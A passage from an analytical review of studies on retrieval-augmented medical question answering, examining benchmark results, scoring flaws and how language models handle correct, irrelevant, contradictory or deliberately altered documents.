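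Relevant passages are harder to find for exam questions. MedQA questions include patient details and average 177 tokens, compared with 24 for PubMedQA. MedMCQA questions are short, but one like "which of these drugs is safe in pregnancy?" contains little information to search with once the answer options are removed. On the exam sets, GPT-3.5 gained nothing from eight or fewer passages and improved slowly as the number rose to 32. The useful passages may have been scattered far down the ranking.

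The language model can also answer more of the questions without retrieval, and the answer options let it rule out wrong ones. GPT-3.5 scored 65.0% on MedQA without retrieved passages and between 63.5% and 67.5% with them, depending on whether they came from PubMed, textbooks, clinical reference articles or Wikipedia.

On BioASQ, by contrast, retrieving from the wrong collection lowered the score sharply. GPT-3.5 scored 74.3% closed-book but only 55.5% to 61.3% with passages from textbooks, which would rarely cover the research in question. It could evidently answer some of these questions correctly until it was given unhelpful passages. This is good evidence of the third fault, misplaced trust, although the model may also have answered "no" because the passages didn't support a "yes".

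GPT-3.5 also seems to have left some retrieved evidence unused. When Xiong and colleagues grouped questions by where the supporting abstract appeared in the prompt, the model's accuracy was lowest when the abstract was in the middle and rose again towards the end. The position itself probably mattered, because accuracy should have kept falling if lower-ranked abstracts simply belonged to harder questions.

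### Five open models and four collections

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about retrieval in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (June 2026). They tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten datasets. Three were exam sets, and the other seven required free-text answers, mostly to questions from patients and other members of the public.

They searched four collections: 16.2 million PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, posts from Yahoo Answers, and doctors' replies to patients from HealthCareMagic. The four retrieval methods were BM25, a simpler keyword method called TF-IDF, the biomedical retriever MedCPT, and a combination of BM25 and MedCPT. In the main runs, the reader always received the top five documents.

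On the free-text questions, retrieving from the best collection raised each model's average ROUGE-L score by 0.35 to 1.2 points. The clearest gains were on 80 BioASQ questions that ask for a summary of research findings. With PubMed abstracts, Llama-3.1-8B's score on these questions rose from 21.7 to 27.4. On the other six question sets, most changes were under one point, and many were negative.

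Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters far more than retrieval, but their free-text scores don't show this. The five closed-book averages span only 1.3 points, and Mistral-7B scores slightly higher than Qwen2.5-72B. The scores measure shared words, and if they barely differ between a 7-billion-parameter model and one ten times larger, they could easily fail to reflect an improvement in medical accuracy as well.

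The multiple-choice results are clearer. This table shows average accuracy on MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU, with the range across the four collections.

| Reader | Closed-book | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.7 | 68.6–72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 77.3–80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 79.7–81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6 | 84.0–84.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4 | 82.3–86.9 |

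All three small models lost accuracy with every collection. Nourbakhsh and colleagues say the two large models stayed within 1–2 points of their closed-book scores, but Llama-3.1-70B lost 4.1 points with HealthCareMagic and 2.8 with textbooks. On MedQA, it scored higher with passages from Yahoo Answers (91.7%) than with passages from medical textbooks (81.1%), even though those textbooks are meant to prepare students for the exam.

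The 2024 and 2026 studies disagree less than Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest when they present their findings as a challenge to the earlier gains. Those gains were concentrated in PubMedQA and the yes-or-no BioASQ questions, which the main tests in 2026 left out. Both studies found little or no benefit from retrieval on exams, but did find a benefit on BioASQ when the collection was PubMed. The newer study also supplied five documents instead of 32, and GPT-3.5 had not gained on exams with five in the earlier study either. In a separate test of how many documents to supply, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B did best with 25 or more, while Mistral-7B declined after three.

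### Unusually high closed-book scores

The closed-book scores in the 2026 study are surprisingly high. Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.8% on MedQA and 80.8% on MedMCQA, but *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) reports 60.3% and 57.0% for the same model. The gap is similar for Mistral-7B, which scored 77.9% and 72.6% in the 2026 study but 52.6% and 46.3% in *MedJudgeRAG* (Seo, Cho and Kim, 2026).

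A model may have seen exam questions in training, but that would raise its score in every study, so it does not explain why the results differ. Sampling could affect results on MedMCQA, where Nourbakhsh and colleagues used 1,000 questions, but not on MedQA, where all three studies used the same 1,273. Step-by-step reasoning does not explain the difference for Mistral-7B either, because Seo and colleagues prompted for it.

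The most likely explanation is the scoring. *AgenticRag-R1* (2026) reports 84% on MedQA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when a larger language model judged the answers, even though only 39% of the responses were in the required format. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report 83.7% for the same model. They give no rule for marking multiple-choice answers, and in the prompts they print, they ask for a detailed clinical response, not a letter. A lenient judge could produce scores like these, but the similarity between the two may be a coincidence.

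Another result suggests that the scores measure more than medical knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82.9% with one worked example in the prompt to 10.1% with ten. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so many of its responses to the ten-example prompt probably contained no answer that the scoring could recognise.

If some of the loss from retrieval has the same cause, that part is a formatting problem and not a failure to understand medicine. Still, Seo and colleagues also found that retrieval lowered scores. They extracted answers with a fixed rule and supplied five documents from PubMed and textbooks. Mistral-7B lost 2.0 points on MedQA and 4.7 on MedMCQA, and Llama-3-8B lost 10.8 and 9.3.

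Other studies have found gains. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) compares forty configurations on MedQA and reports that retrieval from textbooks significantly improved accuracy. *MRAG* reports improvements on all its tasks, with larger models benefiting more. Retrieval seems to have no consistent effect on medical question answering, and the choice of retriever, collection and prompt can determine whether it helps or harms.

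### When the passages are sufficient

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also ran a smaller test that comes closer to isolating the reader. They retrieved PubMed abstracts for PubMedQA questions and had a language model judge whether the retrieved text contained enough information for a correct answer. They then kept 100 questions for which all four retrieval methods had found enough information by this standard. The hit rate on these questions is close to 1, so the score estimates a1, the reader's accuracy when it has the evidence.

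A second version had 20 unrelated documents mixed in with the retrieved ones. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the range across the four retrieval methods.

| Reader | Closed-book | Sufficient passages | With 20 unrelated documents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41 | 54–66 | 26–34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41 | 44–58 | 24–30 |
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 39–53 | 31–35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41 | 36–40 | 25–31 |
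| Qwen2.5-72B | 38 | 35–38 | 23–28 |

With BM25, Llama-3.1-70B rose from 41% to 66%, while Qwen2.5-72B fell from 38% to 35%. That drop is only three questions, and each score has a sampling error of about five points, so the safe conclusion is that Qwen2.5-72B did not benefit. The best result, 66%, still left about a third of the questions wrong.

With the unrelated documents, every model did worse than it had with no passages. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 66% to 26% with BM25, well below its closed-book score.

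Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the models' limited ability to use evidence. This test is their best support for that claim, but there are reasons for caution.

The passages may have differed in how well they supported an answer. On the same 100 questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 66% with BM25's passages and 54% with MedCPT's, although the judge had accepted both sets as sufficient. The judge may have accepted abstracts that addressed the question without settling it. It may also have accepted a different paper with a different conclusion, and a model that followed that paper would be marked wrong.

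The scores are also suspiciously low, mostly below the 55.2% that always answering "yes" earns on the full test set. Most of the scores with unrelated documents are even below the roughly 33% expected from guessing at random among the three answers. If the documents had only distracted the models, their scores should be near their closed-book scores or near chance, so the models may have answered "maybe" too often or given answers that the scoring did not recognise.

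Older models did much better under similar conditions. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral scored over 67% on PubMedQA with 32 passages, of which at most a few can have contained the answer. The other passages were at least on related subjects, which should make them harder to ignore than unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues report 75.2% on PubMedQA for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, using a standard testing program that supplies the right abstract and compares the probabilities of the three possible answers. This model family can evidently use such abstracts when tested this way.

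The main experiments provide even weaker support. Expert and lay collections gave similar results, so Nourbakhsh and colleagues argue that retrieval quality is not the limit. But the results would also be similar if none of the collections supplied much useful evidence for these questions, or if the models could already answer most of them without retrieval. And a model that merely failed to use the retrieved passages would score the same as it did without them, but the small models scored worse. Reliance on misleading passages, distraction by irrelevant ones or trouble with the longer prompt would explain those losses better.

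The paper's conclusion is more careful and fairer than its abstract. It describes poor use of evidence as "one possible explanation" and acknowledges that the experiments "do not directly measure evidence utilization or grounding". The test with sufficient passages suggests that some models fail to use good evidence, but it does not show that this is the main reason retrieval helps less than expected.

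### What the comparison can locate

Testing a model with and without retrieval is a good way to find out whether a particular retriever and collection improve its score. It is much less useful for finding the fault when they don't.

Suppose that passages correct a fraction f of the answers that the model would have got wrong, and spoil a fraction s of those it would have got right. If c is closed-book accuracy, the change in accuracy is

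A − c = f·(1 − c) − s·c

If retrieved passages correct 40% of a model's wrong answers and make 3% of its right answers wrong, a model that scores 60% without retrieval gains 14.2 points. A model that scores 94.7% loses 0.7 points, because it has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to lose. A model can therefore use evidence well even if retrieval barely changes its score or lowers it slightly.

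The same change in score can also come from very different behaviour. If accuracy falls by one point, the passages may have spoiled 1% of the answers and corrected none, or spoiled 11% and corrected 10%. Researchers can tell these cases apart by reporting how many answers changed in each direction, but they also need a record of which retrievals succeeded to separate the retriever's effect from the reader's.

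Even then, the test needs a matching comparison on general questions to show that specialist material is the cause. The 2026 study also provides no direct evidence about general retrieval tuning, because none of its five models had it. Specialist text alone doesn't explain the results that do span several fields. In Varshney and Yadav's runs, retrieval raised the average score of an untuned 4-billion-parameter model by 9.3 points in medicine but lowered it by 2.1 in science, where many of the questions are at school level.

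### Newer models

The models in these studies are now well behind the best available, and newer ones have less to gain from retrieval on the usual tests. *From Small to Large* (2026), published in November, reports that GPT-5.6 Luna answers 94.7% of MedQA questions correctly without retrieval, so perfect passages could add at most 5.3 points. The most recent comparison with and without retrieval that includes a model of this generation is in the updated version of *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025). It reports that ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy on medical benchmarks for six of nine models and lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.6 points.

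These losses don't rule out gaps in the newer models' knowledge. When *From Small to Large* removed the answer options, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell to 76.5% on MedQA and from 83.8% to 52.1% on MedMCQA. Some of that fall may come from stricter marking or from questions that make little sense without their options. But free-text versions leave much more room for passages to help, and they are closer to what a doctor or patient would ask.

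## Experiments that control which documents the model reads

In a comparison with and without retrieval, a poor score may only mean that the retriever found nothing useful. Researchers can rule this out by choosing the documents themselves. When they give the model an oracle passage, one known to contain the evidence, the hit rate is 1 and the score measures a1 directly. They can also supply a document with a wrong answer and count how often the model repeats it. Because the questions stay the same, a change in score can't come from a change in their difficulty.

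A document that contradicts the correct answer is a harsher test than passages that lack the evidence, such as passages about another drug. With those passages, the model can still answer from what it learned in training.

### General models and their biomedical versions

The main experiment of this kind in medicine is HealthContradict, which Zhang and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in January 2026. It has 81 yes-or-no questions of the sort people type into a search engine, such as whether copper bracelets reduce the pain of arthritis. The questions come from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations. TREC's assessors had already labelled many web pages by the answer each one supports. Zhang and colleagues used these pages to make 920 pairs, each with one page that supports "yes" and one that supports "no" on the same question. No page appears twice.

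Each model answered under five conditions: with no document, with only the correct document, with only the incorrect one, and with both documents in each of the two orders. Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to YES and NO as the next word and counted the more probable word as its answer, instead of asking for a written answer. The table shows accuracy in percent, with each biomedical model listed below the general model it was built from.

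| Model | No document | Correct | Incorrect | Correct, then incorrect | Incorrect, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 38.3 | 28.6 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| BioMed-Llama-3.2-1B | 33.8 | 48.3 | 35.2 | 51.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 76.7 | 54.7 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8 | 87.6 | 41.5 | 70.2 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
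| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |

In all three pairs, the correct document lowered the general model's score and raised the biomedical model's. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 77.9% to 70.0%, while Meditron3-8B rose from 82.4% to 91.1%. The Qwen pair is even more striking because the two models were level without a document. At face value, this is much better evidence that general models have trouble using medical text than a benchmark ranking is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that biomedical models are strong partly because they use correct documents and resist incorrect ones.

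GPT-4o does not fit this account. Although it is a general-purpose model, it gained 20 points from the correct document and scored higher than every biomedical model. GPT-4.1-mini gained 15.3 points. A lack of biomedical tuning was therefore not the only thing that held back the small general models.

Without a document, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was wrong on 22.1% of the instances, and the correct document fixed only a third of those errors. Zhang and colleagues call the remaining errors "over-reliance on parametric knowledge". But on another 15.3% of the instances, the model was right without a document and wrong with the correct one. These make up half of its errors with the document. Neither over-reliance on parametric knowledge nor trust in a wrong document can explain them, because the model's parametric knowledge and the document both supported the right answer.

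The Qwen pair raises a different doubt. Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B scored 10.9 points higher than the general model with correct documents and 13.2 points lower with incorrect ones (41.5% against 54.7%). It apparently followed documents more closely, whether they were right or wrong. If a share r of the documents is correct, its lead over the general model is

10.9·r − 13.2·(1 − r)

which is positive only when r is above about 0.55. Meditron3-8B, in contrast, beat its general counterpart with both kinds of document. Biomedical training therefore had no consistent effect on resistance to bad ones.

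### Questions, documents and base models

The 920 instances cover only 81 questions, with about 11 instances for each, so the scores without a document are based on just 81 answers. Zhang and colleagues report very small p-values from a test that treats the instances as independent. But a model that has trouble with one question is likely to have trouble with all the page pairs for that question, so the test understates the uncertainty.

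The correct answer is "no" for 73.5% of the instances, so a program that always answered "no" would score higher than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did with the correct document. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 28.6% with the correct document, close to the 26.5% that always answering "yes" would earn. A general tendency to answer "yes" more often can therefore look like a failure to read the document. This tendency does not fully explain the larger Llama model's result, because its macro F1, which gives "yes" and "no" equal weight, still fell from 76.5 to 69.1.

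The documents are also very long for a RAG system, averaging 2,347 words with a maximum of 30,444. Both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Meditron3-8B did best with the shortest prompts, but Meditron3-8B's performance fell less as the prompts grew, so some of its advantage may come from handling long text better rather than from medical knowledge.

Most of the documents are also ordinary web pages rather than specialist text. A page counts as correct if its answer matches the scientific evidence, even if its reasoning is poor. In one example about coffee, the correct page says that green coffee can be taken before or after meals and is "known to be useful for weight loss". Ignoring this page would not show that a model cannot read medical text.

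Zhang and colleagues' own PubMedQA results are a better test of specialist prose, because their testing program supplied the right research abstract with each question. The biomedical model scored 0.2 points higher than the general one in the 1-billion-parameter Llama pair and 2.6 points higher in the larger Llama pair, but 0.8 points lower in the Qwen pair. Each score has a sampling error of about two points, so these differences are not clear evidence that biomedical training helped the models read abstracts.

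Finally, the Qwen pair starts from a base model with no instruction tuning. Zhang and colleagues describe its biomedical version as not instruction-tuned either, but if the medical training included questions and answers, that version would have had practice in answering questions, which the base model lacked. Comparing the two models therefore can't separate the effect of that practice from the effect of the medical content.

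### The same test with a different prompt format

In *When Evidence Conflicts* (May 2026), Han, Lan and Kilicoglu reran HealthContradict on six open models, five general-purpose models and Meditron3-8B. The last column shows the share of answers that changed when the two documents swapped places.

| Model | No document | Correct | Incorrect | Correct first | Correct second | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
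| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.3 | 82.8 | 34.2 | 70.5 | 61.5 | 25.1 |
| Meditron3-8B | 83.4 | 90.4 | 42.8 | 78.5 | 71.3 | 16.5 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 81.8 | 92.0 | 44.2 | 84.7 | 65.3 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 80.3 | 94.9 | 41.1 | 86.6 | 72.9 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5 | 95.2 | 56.2 | 91.1 | 75.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2 | 94.5 | 36.5 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 11.4 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct now gains 6.5 points from the correct document, whereas it lost 7.9 in the original study. Meditron3-8B gains 7.0. The difference between the two models' gains has shrunk from 16.6 points to 0.5. Meditron3-8B has also lost most of its special resistance to incorrect documents, which now lower its score by 40.6 points and Llama's by 42.1.

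The difference probably comes from the prompts. Han and colleagues wrapped each prompt in the chat format that instruction-tuned models learn in training, a step that Zhang and colleagues do not mention. Han and colleagues also ended their prompts with the word "Answer:", whereas the original prompts, as printed, end with the document itself. A model that has just read 2,000 words of a web page may not begin its answer with the next word. Scores without a document hardly changed between the two studies, which fits this explanation. It would also explain why Llama gave some wrong answers even when its memory and the document both supported the right one.

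The clearest result in favour of biomedical training depends on how the experimenters formatted the prompt. However, Han and colleagues did not vary the format on its own, so other differences in set-up may have contributed. When given the correct document, all four newer general models beat Meditron3-8B, including one with half as many parameters.

### Swapping two documents

Retrievers often return pages that disagree, and the model must choose between them. Changing the order of two pages adds no information, so it shouldn't change the answer. Han and colleagues found that it changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, with an average of 18.6%.

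All six models did better when the correct document came first, by an average of 11.1 points. Phi-4 had the largest gap, at 19.3 points. Document order changed 25.2% of its answers. Together, these figures imply that about 22% of its answers were right only when the correct document came first, and about 3% only when it came second. Qwen3.5-9B's gap of 2.1 points could be chance, so newer models may be less sensitive to document order, but this is evidence from only one model.

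Qwen3-8B answered "yes" to the question of whether exercise can lower cholesterol when the correct document came first and "no" when it came second, each time with a probability of nearly 100%. Across the models, confidence was a much worse guide to accuracy when the documents were incorrect. It differed from accuracy by an average of 45.6 points, compared with 5.7 points when the documents were correct.

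Han and colleagues therefore trained a separate program to estimate the risk of a confident mistake, and combined its estimate with the model's confidence to decide which questions to answer. When the models received only incorrect documents and answered just the quarter of questions rated safest, this raised accuracy by 33.4 points over using confidence alone. The improvement may not carry over to real use, because the program was trained on instances in which every document was incorrect, and a working system has no label marking such cases. The program's inputs also included a numerical summary of each question, and the same 81 questions recur throughout the data. Unless the training and test sets contained different questions, the program could have learned which questions the models tend to answer incorrectly.

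### Drug doses and general facts

HealthContradict has no matching set of general questions, so it cannot show whether medical documents are harder to use than others. An older experiment, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), allows this comparison. It gave six models 1,294 questions in six subjects, each with a document that contained the answer. For 249 questions about drug doses, the documents came from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians. The other questions were about recent news, Olympic records, and the names, places and years in Wikipedia articles. The table shows accuracy in percent with the correct document.

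| Model | Drug doses | Sports records | Locations | News | Years | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.3 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 97.1 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Claude Opus | 82.7 | 95.3 | 93.5 | 96.6 | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 77.5 | 88.0 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.1 | 79.6 | 87.5 | 90.8 | 98.0 | 98.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.5 | 84.3 | 92.0 | 95.8 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3 | 59.8 | 52.4 | 91.5 | 91.2 | 97.5 | 92.5 |

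Drug doses were the hardest subject for five of the six models, although every model had the right document. This supports the idea that specialist passages are harder to use, and failed retrieval can't explain it. Numbers alone can't explain it either, because the news questions also have numerical answers. Strong memories that override the document don't seem to explain it either, because GPT-4o was slightly more confident in its closed-book answers about names than about doses, yet it got 99% of the names right once it had the document.

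A page about a drug often lists many doses, for different conditions, ages and forms of the medicine, so the reader has to choose among similar numbers. Sports records, the next hardest subject for most of the models, come from tables with much the same problem. The difficulty may therefore lie in finding one number among many, which medical pages often require. Some of the questions, which GPT-4o wrote and checked, may also be flawed. If a question leaves out the form of the drug, it can have several right answers.

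The gap is also small compared with the improvement from providing the documents, which raised accuracy on doses from 57.8% to 86.3% for GPT-4o and from 21.3% to 73.5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The size of the gap today is unknown because these models are more than two years old and each question requires only one fact.

### When the passage contradicts the model's memory

Wu and colleagues built ClashEval mainly to study wrong documents. They multiplied the drug doses in the documents by factors from 0.1 to 10 and altered other facts in similar ways. One question is about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The reference answer is 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document and 30 mg with the correct page. It answered 20 mg again when the page was changed to 3, 12 or 300 mg, but it accepted 45 mg. The models generally followed small errors more often than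 large ones, which makes plausible mistakes more worrying than absurd ones.

Across all subjects, when a model's closed-book answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When the closed-book answer was wrong and the document was right, both followed the document about 90% of the time. So a model can follow wrong documents less often without making less use of correct ones.

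Wu and colleagues tested a simple correction that kept the model's answer without the document whenever the model was relatively more confident in it than in its answer with the document. This raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from following a wrong document fell from 30.4% of cases to 10.7%, but errors from ignoring a right one rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. The test contained far more wrong documents than a normal collection would, so this trade-off could be less favourable in practice.

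Instructions also affect how much a model follows the documents it is given. GPT-4 followed them less when told it could use its own judgement than when told to adhere strictly to the text. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, studied this more systematically, using general questions that have more than one defensible answer. They first identified the answer each model consistently gave without a passage. They then supplied a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly, and varied the task the model had to do with the passage.

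When GPT-5.2 was asked to ignore a passage and answer from memory, it scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% if the contradiction was absurd. When it was asked to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an absurd contradiction than with a passage that agreed with its memory. In both tasks, therefore, the model sometimes used the source it was supposed to ignore. Contradictions had little effect when the model only had to copy out a sentence.

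This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether models stick to what they remember or too readily accept what they read. It also means that a result from one set of instructions is weak evidence for what would happen under another. Repeating a passage helped models on tasks that depended on it, and harmed answers from memory less than adding an explanation of the contradiction did.

Conflict can also distort the measurements. Sun and colleagues describe an answer that accurately summarised a passage recommending motor oil for toothache. GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, although the task was to report the passage's content. A judge that decides whether passages are sufficient, as in the test by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, could make the same kind of mistake.

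### Clinical trials with the treatment replaced

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, January 2026) used real research prose to test conflict. Its 203 questions come from a set based on Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of medical trials. Each question asks whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, and comes with the reports of the relevant trials.

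A language model then replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug such as mustard gas or heroin. Everything else stayed the same, including the results. This produced 809 altered records. Nine models, from 7-billion-parameter open models to GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered the questions in these records and could always choose "uncertain".

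The models chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones when they had no trial reports, but with the reports they answered almost as they had for the original questions. Even when the models were told to be sceptical, the share of "uncertain" answers rose by less than 13 percentage points on average for every model. Larger models did no better. For poisons and illegal drugs, up to 80% of the responses gave no sign that anything was wrong.

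Responses that showed some awareness of the problem often gave an explanation that made the odd term seem sensible. One model wrote that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. In a case study of a single model, Mo and colleagues tracked its internal representation of the word "toaster" through a set of altered reports. After about six mentions, the representation resembled that of a medical treatment. The same number of mentions scattered through random trial sentences did not produce this effect.

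HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model based on the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was no more likely than Qwen to become uncertain, and in some examples it missed substitutions that Qwen flagged. HuatuoGPT was also trained in step-by-step reasoning, so its medical training may not explain these results.

Mo and colleagues tried two remedies on two small models. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the reports and added a warning about implausible or dangerous content before the small model read them. In the second, the small model answered from memory and was then given that answer along with the reports. Both remedies made the models slightly more uncertain, but the models still tended to accept the altered evidence.

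These results are bad for safety, but they suggest that the models can read specialist text fairly well. A model can't have learned about a treatment with a made-up name during training, so it has to work out the answer from the trial reports. It still matched the reviewers' conclusions about as often as it did with the real name. It might recognise a famous trial from other details, but that probably doesn't explain most of its answers. If the main problem were that general models fail to use medical evidence, replacing the name should have made much more difference.

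It is also debatable whether the models were wrong. They were asked what the supplied studies found, and the altered studies did find a higher or lower outcome. Someone checking a colleague's summary might assume that "ladder" was a code name or a typo and still report the result. The more serious failure is that the models gave no warning. A good answer could report the finding and add that heroin is not a plausible treatment for the condition.

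### When following the passage is the wrong behaviour

HealthContradict's scores are similarly ambiguous because its prompts tell the model to answer from the supplied document. When that document is incorrect, a model that answers from it is marked wrong, so a low score partly reflects how well the model follows instructions.

Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study in which nine models received more than a million prompts and often repeated false medical claims from realistic hospital notes. The researchers inserted one invented recommendation into each of a set of real discharge summaries, according to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026). One recommendation was that a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet drink cold milk. How a model should handle such a recommendation depends on its task. A model summarising the note for a doctor should probably include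 the recommendation and question it, while one advising the patient should not repeat it.

Sometimes the retrieved passage is correct and what the model learned is out of date. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond when clinical guidelines change, which can lead them to give outdated or contradictory treatment advice. A new guideline contradicts what the model learned, as an altered document does, but the model should follow the new guideline.

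For a yes-or-no question, simple probability gives a rule. Let m be the chance that the model's memory is right and r the chance that the passage is right, and assume that their errors are independent. If the two disagree, the chance that the passage is the correct one is

r·(1 − m) / [r·(1 − m) + m·(1 − r)]

This probability is above one half exactly when r is greater than m. If memory is right 80% of the time, the model should follow a current guideline that is right 95% of the time, because the guideline will be correct in 83% of their disagreements. It should not follow a web page that is right 60% of the time, because the page will be correct in only 27%. For the belief that mustard gas is not a medicine, m is so close to 1 that hardly any source is reliable enough to overturn it.

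The break-even formula for the hit rate also shows how reliable a collection must be before a model benefits from it. The share of correct documents replaces the hit rate, and accuracy with an incorrect document replaces a0. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the break-even share is 39% for GPT-4o, 71% for Meditron3-8B and 92% for Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B. In Han and colleagues' results, it is 87% for Qwen3.5-9B, which used correct documents well but also followed most of the incorrect ones. A collection in which one document in five is wrong would lower that model's accuracy because it follows incorrect documents, not because it has difficulty with medical text.

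To apply the rule, a reader needs to estimate r. In HealthContradict, it gets only the text of the page, so it has little except its own memory, which the page contradicts, to judge the page by. The publisher, date and type of study would be better guides, but many systems split documents into passages and may lose those details before the text reaches the reader.

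## Training experiments on whether general practice carries over

Experiments that control the documents show how a trained reader uses them, but not whether its training caused that behavior. To find out, researchers need to train a reader on general material and test the same model before and after, in several fields. If the general score rises but the specialist score stays the same, the tuning has failed to transfer. The tuning has done harm if the specialist score falls below the original model's, and a hospital that adopted the tuned reader would then have been better off with the original.

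### Readers trained on Wikipedia paragraphs

Xu and colleagues cite an experiment on older systems as evidence of distribution shift. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) tested more than 100 models built for SQuAD, a set of questions that each come with a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer as a phrase. The researchers paid online workers to write new questions in the same way about newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. On average, the models' F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words, fell by 3.8 points on the newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, and their scores fell by only 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, so the new questions were not much harder for people.

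This is good evidence that domain shift can make a reader model less accurate, because the models always had the right passage and retrieval could not fail. The implications for medicine are less clear. The models predate today's language models and only had to copy a phrase. They lost accuracy on informal texts but little on edited news, and medical abstracts are edited like news but cover unfamiliar subjects. Miller and colleagues also couldn't explain the losses by the type of answer, the sentence structure or the reasoning required, so it is hard to predict how the models would perform on other kinds of text. Some models with more varied training lost less accuracy, but many did not.

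### 450,000 general questions

Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of the claim with modern reader models in *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation*. They combined ten question sets, including Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA, into one set of about 450,000 questions and retrieved five passages for each question from Wikipedia and a collection of web pages. They used LoRA to fine-tune three instruction-following models on this material. About 2.6% of the questions come from SciQ, so this general mix contains a little science.

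The benchmark covers 13 domains, from biomedicine and finance to cooking and university course rules. The retrieval system was the same before and after tuning, and another language model judged the answers. The "document-dependent" questions in this table cover film plots, course syllabuses and IBM technical support, and a model can rarely answer them from memory.

| Reader | General | Biomedical | Web search | Document-dependent | Long-form |
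|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.53 → 0.65 | 0.59 → 0.63 | 0.53 → 0.68 | 0.44 → 0.41 | 0.52 → 0.42 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.75 → 0.82 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 0.61 → 0.49 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.72 → 0.85 | 0.52 → 0.50 | 0.65 → 0.53 |

These scores allow the before-and-after comparison that SimRAG lacks. D, the gain in the specialist field minus the gain in the general one, is −8 points for the smallest model, −5 for Llama-3-8B and −4 for Mistral-7B. All three values are negative, as domain shift predicts. Tuning failed to transfer to biomedicine for the two larger models, and it made all three models worse on long-form questions. Misrahi and colleagues conclude that standard tuning does not generalise beyond its training data.

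The web-search column doesn't fit that conclusion. Those questions come from SearchQA, which was not in the training mix, but all three models gained more on them than on the general questions.

### Short answers and long ones

The results for individual tests suggest a different explanation. This table shows them for Llama-3-8B, in percent. The last column gives results from a second version of the training, in which another model wrote the answers.

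| Test | Usual answer | Untuned | Tuned on short answers | Tuned on teacher-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | short | 69.8 | 77.9 | 72.9 |
| PopQA (general facts) | short | 60.0 | 64.2 | 58.6 |
| SearchQA (trivia) | short | 74.5 | 82.4 | 79.7 |
| ParaphraseRC (film plots) | short | 62.5 | 65.5 | 61.7 |
| SyllabusQA (courses) | short | 25.7 | 34.6 | 36.6 |
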